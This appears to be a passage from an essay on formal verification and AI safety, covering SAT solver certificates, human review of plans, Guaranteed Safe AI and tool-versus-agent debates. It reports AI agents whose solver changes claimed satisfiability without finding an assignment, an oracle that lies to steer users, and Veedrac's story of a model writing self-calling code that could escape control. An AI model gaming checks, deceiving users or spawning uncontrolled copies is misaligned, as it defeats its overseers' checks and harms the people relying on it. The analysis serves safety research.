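*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes a system designed for such inspection. It checks whether contracts follow a company's own policies, and was tested on non-disclosure agreements. The system first turns the policies into explicit logical rules and a list of questions about the contract. Language models answer the questions using passages from the contract, and a conventional program applies the rules. The company can read, test and update the rules separately from the answers, but it decides whether to do so.

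Other pipelines rely more on language models. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) aims to make chatbots comply with written policies. To create training data, a language model writes questions and answers based on a policy document, and a language model also translates them into SMT-LIB. If the same misreading of the policy recurs across the translations, a formalizer trained on them may learn it.

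The planning and MaxSAT pipelines described above also run from request to answer without human review. Orvalho and colleagues suggest that real users could refine the encoding interactively, since they have no reference encoding to check against. Amonkar and colleagues warn that systems that use a formalizer's output without validating it may act on answers that no solver checked. These are research systems, so they don't show how often companies review encodings in everyday use.

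### The pressure to remove the reader

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such review will not last, because people want results more than advice. A user of Google Maps, for example, would rather be at the destination than know the way. Companies that let their systems act will therefore outcompete those that keep a person in between.

The argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a process can get when only one part of it is sped up. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. The human share of the delay grows as the machines get faster. Suppose a formalizer takes a minute to write an encoding, the solver takes a second, and an engineer takes ten minutes to read the encoding. An instantaneous solver would save one second out of 661, while skipping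 the engineer's review would make the whole process almost eleven times as fast.

The human may also eventually contribute little. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which people played with computer help. At first strong players chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 wins increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square.

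His second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent, because acting lets them choose what to learn from. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but it became superhuman by playing games itself. Likewise, a formalizer that can look through a camera or try the door handle will write a better encoding than one that has only the user's message.

The best reply is that removing people from individual decisions doesn't require removing the limits on what a system can do. Trading programs act without anyone approving each trade, but their owners can tightly restrict what the programs can do. The solver in the US spectrum auction made tens of thousands of checks without a person reading each formula, because its designers had settled in advance what every formula could contain. A company's engineers could do the same with a formalizer by approving a list of facts and actions once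 and letting the model fill in only the day's starting situation and goal. If the engineers spend two days on the list and the robot makes 10,000 deliveries, the review takes a few seconds per delivery. Similarly, a system that may choose its own training examples or ask whether a door is open gains only a very limited power to act. Drexler also expects narrow systems to outcompete agents economically, despite the agents' advantages.

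This reply works well for repeated tasks, where Gwern's argument from speed justifies dropping the review of each plan but not the limits on the system. It works less well for a general assistant, because no fixed list of actions will cover every request. There is also pressure to lengthen the list. Gwern notes that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose not to act. Similarly, adding an action to an encoding and changing nothing else leaves every old plan available, so the best plan's score under that encoding can only stay the same or improve. Companies that compete on speed would therefore have a reason to allow the push in the doorway, unless the law made it expensive.

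## What can be checked before a plan is carried out

Even when a company has a person review the solver's answer before the robot acts on it, that person doesn't have to check all of it by reading. A computer can check part of it more reliably.

A satisfying assignment is easy to check. For the parcel formula, a short program goes through the 147 clauses and confirms that the assignment makes each one true. This check doesn't depend on how the solver found the assignment, so it catches a wrong one even if the solver has a bug or someone has tampered with it.

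The answer "unsatisfiable" is harder to check because it comes with no assignment to test, and a faulty solver could return it for any formula. Amazon relies on this answer to conclude that strangers cannot read a customer's data, and planning software uses it to rule out a shorter plan.

### Proofs of unsatisfiability

Modern solvers therefore also produce a certificate, which is mostly a list of the clauses they have learned. It ends with the empty clause, which no assignment can make true. The meeting formula shows how this works once it has the fifth clause that makes it unsatisfiable:

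1. a ∨ b
2. ¬a ∨ c
3. ¬b ∨ c
4. ¬a ∨ ¬c
5. ¬b ∨ ¬c

The proof has two lines, and the checker can verify both by following their hints, without guessing or searching. Line 6 adds the clause ¬*a* with the hint "2, 4". The checker assumes that *a* is true. Clause 2 then makes *c* true, which makes clause 4 false, so *a* cannot be true. Line 7 adds the empty clause with the hint "6, 1, 3, 5". Line 6 makes *a* false, clause 1 makes *b* true, clause 3 makes *c* true, and clause 5 is then false.

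This format is called LRAT. The older DRAT format has no hints, so the checker has to find the relevant clauses itself. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced LRAT to divide the work between two programs. A fast, unverified program adds the hints, and a second program, whose correctness has been mathematically proved, uses them to check the proof. If the first program makes a mistake, the second rejects the result.

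A verified checker can check a solver's proof while the solver is still running. *Happy Ending* (2024) proves that any 30 points with no three on a line include the corners of an empty hexagon. Its solver sent each proof step straight to such a checker, which avoided storing very large files.

### A proof of 200 terabytes

Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, settled whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3² + 4² = 5², has all three numbers the same colour. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 for the answer. Such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for those from 1 to 7,825.

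The encoding has one variable per number, set to true if the number is red and false if it is blue. Each Pythagorean triple needs two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, they are x₃ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅ (at least one is red) and ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅ (at least one is blue). A computer can check a colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 in a second, but a proof that no valid colouring exists up to 7,825 has to rule out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings.

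Heule and colleagues first coloured the number 2,520 red. This excludes half of all colourings, but it is legitimate because swapping the two colours turns any solution into another solution. DRAT and LRAT allow steps that may remove solutions, as long as they never remove all of them. One program then split the problem into a million cases, and a solver refuted each one. The work took about two days on 800 processor cores.

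The resulting proof took up almost 200 terabytes, or 14 terabytes after compression. Instead of the proof, Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file that records how they split the problem into cases. Anyone can use it to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 hours of processor time and check it in another 16,000. The check verifies the initial simplifications, the refutation of each case, and that the cases together cover every colouring.

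No person could read this proof, but part of the reason for the result can be explained briefly. If 2,520 is red, every solution up to 7,824 makes 5,180 and 5,865 red and 625 and 7,800 blue. Since 5180² + 5865² and 625² + 7800² both equal 7825², the number 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. The long computation is needed to show that those four numbers have these colours in every solution.

The original checker was not verified. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) therefore reconstructed the proof and checked it with a verified program, which took 2,608 days of processor time. It concluded that the theorem holds "provided that its encoding as a propositional formula is correct". This is a small worry here because the program that writes the formula has only 19 lines.

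### Errors in solvers and checkers

These precautions are justified. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found that several widely used solvers, including z3, sometimes return "unsatisfiable" for formulas that have solutions. Some checkers were also faulty. For example, drat-trim, a standard DRAT checker, treats numbers with a leading zero as octal (base 8), so it reads −010 as −8. It therefore accepted a proof that x₈ and ¬x₁₀ contradict each other, although they involve different variables.

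Philipp had AI agents, mostly running on Claude Opus 5.5, write new checkers and proofs that they were correct. The checkers contain 87,245 lines of Rust code. No human reviewed the code or the proofs, but verification programs compared the code with specifications that a human had reviewed.

Verifying the checkers caught many errors but not all of them. In one test, someone swapped a checker's commands for accepting and rejecting proofs, so that it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The altered checker still passed verification because the correctness proof covered the calculation but not the line that prints the result. Philipp then extended the verification to cover that line.

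### Solvers rewritten by language models

Certificates let people use a solver whose code they don't understand. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) used this in SATLUTION, a system described in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*. They gave language-model agents the code of five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition and had them improve it over 70 rounds. One Claude model planned the changes and another made them.

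Each new version had to compile and handle 115 small formulas without crashing. It then had to solve a larger set of formulas with known answers. If it returned an assignment, a program substituted the assignment into the formula, and if it returned "unsatisfiable", an external DRAT checker examined the proof. Only versions that passed went on to a speed test on 400 competition formulas.

Four versions gave answers or proofs that failed validation, eleven crashed on some formulas, and nine were much slower than before. In an earlier trial of 20 rounds without written rules about correctness, seven versions failed. Some of the agents' changes made the solver stop early and report that a formula was satisfiable without having found a satisfying assignment. The check rejects these answers because it requires the assignment.

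The best version solved 347 formulas from the 2025 competition, which was not used in its development. The human-designed winner solved 334 when Yu and colleagues ran it on the same machines, and 327 in the official competition, on different hardware. The agents had added more than 10,000 lines of code during development.

A solver can pass these tests and still be wrong on some formulas. If each new answer comes with a certificate, users can check the answers one at a time, so the solver doesn't have to be correct on every formula.

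A solver's certificate covers only its answer. The solver could delete files or send the formula to a stranger while it runs, and the certificate would still be valid. Anyone using a solver that agents have rewritten should therefore also restrict what the program can access.

Certificates also don't restrict which of several correct answers a solver returns. In the earlier example of a person in the doorway, a solver rigged to prefer plans that involve pushing would pass every check. Users must trust the solver unless they would accept any plan the formula allows.

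### A valid proof of the wrong problem

Philipp's tests also found that a new solver, Sundance, had proved something other than what its user had asked. Input files for SMT solvers can add an assumption temporarily and withdraw it later, but Sundance ignored the withdrawals. If a user asked whether the robot could deliver the parcel with the door locked, withdrew that assumption, and asked again, Sundance would combine everything into one problem and prove that no plan exists. Philipp's verified checker accepted a proof of this kind because it was a valid proof about the formula that Sundance had built. To catch the error, a checker has to read the user's original file.

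Mathematicians face a similar problem when they translate a question into a formula. *Links of minimum degree and exact covering numbers* (2026) uses two separately written encoders and compares their solutions on small cases with solutions found without a formula. It presents this as evidence against an encoding error, but not proof that there is none. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) goes further, calling the correctness of an encoding "impossible to formally guarantee".

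Mathematicians can sometimes prove that an encoding matches the original question. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (2026) presents a tool that turns a solver's certificate into a theorem in Lean, the proof language used in some of the experiments on formalizers. If the encoding is also written in Lean, a mathematician can prove the match there. Readers then only need to check that the theorem states what they wanted to know.

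This works because colourings and hexagons have exact definitions. Nobody can check the parcel formula the same way, because a warehouse has no exact definition to compare it with, so somebody has to look at the door to find out whether it is open.

### Guarantees that depend on a model of the world

Some researchers want similar proofs for AI systems that act in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing alone can't show that a powerful system is safe, because testers may miss serious failures. They note that OpenAI spent months testing ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

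The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. As with a SAT solver's solution, the AI's plan can be checked without understanding how it was found.

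For example, we can fix the parcel robot's three-step plan and add a person who may be in room A, the doorway or room B. At each step, the person can stay where they are or move to a neighbouring place. A SAT solver then searches for a sequence of movements that puts the person in the doorway while the robot goes through it. It finds one easily, and the satisfying assignment describes a possible accident.

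Now suppose the encoder adds a warning light and a clause saying that people stay out of the doorway while it is on. If the light is on whenever the robot goes through, the formula is unsatisfiable, and a certificate proves that the plan is safe for every movement the model allows. But the proof gives little assurance if people in the building ignore the light.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest representing people by a set of possible behaviours instead of a prediction. They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable. A set avoids the need for such a model, but it has to include whatever people might do.

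Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. At level 0 there is no model. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody understands, and at level 3 human experts have fully audited the model. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics, and level 5 requires no model because the specification holds in every possible world. Engineers have written adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers. For more open settings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the world models as programs. This would bring back the errors that formalizers make.

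An uncertain model can still support a guarantee, though a weaker one. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe over *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this bound is 99.7% for three steps but only about 37% for a thousand. A 99% guarantee over a thousand steps requires an error rate of about one in 100,000.

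### Whether anyone can write the model

In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather spend the effort working out which specific threats people are worried about.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that people should be extremely sceptical of claims that formal verification will soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and even with such rules, getting accurate enough data about a particular situation would be very hard.

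Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because an engineer can question a stated assumption, such as that people obey the warning light, but might never notice one hidden in test data.

Their other reply is less convincing. They argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans that endanger humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. But such an AI could succeed without an accurate model by correcting its mistakes as it goes. The robot that replanned after every step recovered its parcel even when a colleague moved it, although its encoding did not represent colleagues. An AI also needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover everything that might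 happen.

The argument continued in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the proposal. One reader asked how anyone could describe human psychology broadly enough to be sure of including every possible reaction. If the description is too narrow, the guarantee may fail, but if it allows people to do almost anything, hardly any useful system will pass. Another comment called it "risible" to claim that useful descriptions of this kind are feasible. A more sympathetic reader thought the approach could still improve software security.

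Software seems the most promising case, because a programming language defines what each instruction does. Philipp's agents wrote 44,653 lines for the proof assistant Isabelle, which also suggests that AI will make proofs much less work to produce. That strengthens the case for the verifier but doesn't help much with the world model. Even in Philipp's software-only system, a human still had to decide whether the specifications meant what they should.

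### Showing the plan to a person

A person can check a plan against the world rather than against the formula. This was the safeguard in Karnofsky's proposal for tool AI, software that shows its best plan instead of carrying it out. He sketched such a planner as a short program. Its last line reports the best action found, breaks it into parts, and shows what would happen at different times and under different conditions.

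In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky argues that this last line hides a hard problem. Suppose Deep Blue, the chess computer, recommends a pawn move and the user asks why. The full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Or suppose an AI recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. The user would have to take this on faith, because people can't work out for themselves how the protein will fold.

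The programmers might then tell the AI to prefer plans that people can understand. But to do this, it has to predict how the user will react, and the explanation becomes one more thing for it to optimise. Yudkowsky cites an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that he will soon die whatever he does. The patient kills himself in despair, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true. An AI scored on outcomes instead of accuracy may lie whenever a lie leads the user to do what it counts as best.

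Yudkowsky's reply is about a planner smarter than people, and much of it doesn't apply to weaker systems. The user of a route planner knows what roads are and can see where the route goes. The parcel planner's report is even simpler, because a fixed table translates goAB@2 into "go to room B". The formula has no variables for the reader's reactions, so the solver cannot select a plan for how it sounds.

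His point about Deep Blue applies to a solver if the plan is long or obscure. For example, any position of a Rubik's Cube can be solved in at most 20 moves. Anyone can check such a solution by making the moves, but few people could say what the fifth move is for.

A program has already checked the clauses, so there is little point in a person checking them again. The person reviewing a warehouse plan is looking for what the encoder left out, which means working out what each action would do in the actual building. That is hard when the reviewer can't tell what an action is for. Not knowing an action's purpose doesn't matter with a cube, because turning its faces has no side effects.

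### Dangerous answers without an agent

Yudkowsky's oracle has an aim, such as giving accurate reports. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac argues that a system's answers could be dangerous even if the system had no aims. Veedrac imagines a very capable language model with no memory between answers, no long-term plans and no wish to gain resources.

A user asks a language model for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way, and the model outputs a short program. If run, the program would prompt the same model for a list of ideas, have it write code for each one, and execute all the code.

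In the story, the user reads the program, decides not to run it and comes to no harm. Veedrac describes what might have happened if the user had run it. The program might have crashed or ordered far too many paperclips. Or one copy of the model might have detected poor coordination among the copies and written code to organise them. The collection of programs might then have improved itself until it was powerful enough to kill everyone.

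The original model wrote the program because it was a good answer to the question, not because the model had this outcome as a goal. Veedrac therefore locates the danger in highly optimised answers, which include agents because a system that pursues a goal is an effective way to get many things done. If the user forbids the model to call itself, the most effective answer may be to call a different model.

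The last part of the story is speculation and assumes an extraordinarily capable model. But the first step is ordinary, since coding agents already write and run programs, and a program can easily call a language model.

The example also complicates the case for showing plans to people. The program is about ten lines long, and the user understands every line. But the harmful commands aren't in it, because the model would write them only after the program started. A reader has to notice that the program will run commands that haven't been written yet.

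Not running the program prevents the harm in this case, and Veedrac agrees that holding back is easier when there is no agent. But the essay gives other cases in which a reviewer could approve the answer for good reasons and the harm would come later. The model might help the user invent self-replicating nanotechnology for a paperclip factory. The user would control the factory, but sending it the wrong string of bits would kill everyone. Or the model might help design much better computers, which someone else could use to build a dangerous AI.

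### When the solution is a program

A SAT solver can return a program too. To get one, the encoder replaces the sequence of actions with a rule that specifies the robot's action in every situation. The parcel robot has six possible situations, so the rule is a table with six rows, each containing an action or "wait". The formula contains a copy of the parcel problem for each starting situation. All the copies use the same table, and each requires the parcel to be in room B after four steps.

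Exactly four tables satisfy this formula. In all four, the robot delivers the parcel in the same way, but what it does afterwards differs. In one table, it waits wherever it is. In another, it drives back and forth between the rooms forever.

Someone reading six rows would probably notice the endless driving. But if the robot had to take 20 independent facts into account, the table would have 1,048,576 rows. Reading it at one row every ten seconds, day and night, would take about four months. The solver could instead return a compact circuit like the ones in the earlier thought experiment about fast solvers, but a person would find it hard to predict the robot's behavior from a list of logic gates.

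An engineer can use a SAT solver to check a delivery robot's program even if nobody could read it. For example, the engineer can check whether the robot could ever keep driving after delivering a parcel. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", a certificate proves that this never happens within the number of steps that the formula covers. The method only covers faults that the engineer thinks to check for.

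The three-step parcel plan is much easier to review, partly because it is short but mainly because the reader knows what each step does. Suppose the author adds a seventh action to the description, "ask the AI assistant to deal with it", and lists its effect as the parcel being in room B. The planner tries horizon 1 first and now finds a plan there, which is to ask the assistant. This plan satisfies every clause and is shorter and easier to read than any earlier plan for the parcel problem. But like Veedrac's program, it doesn't show what will happen. To judge it, the reader would have to find out what the assistant can do.
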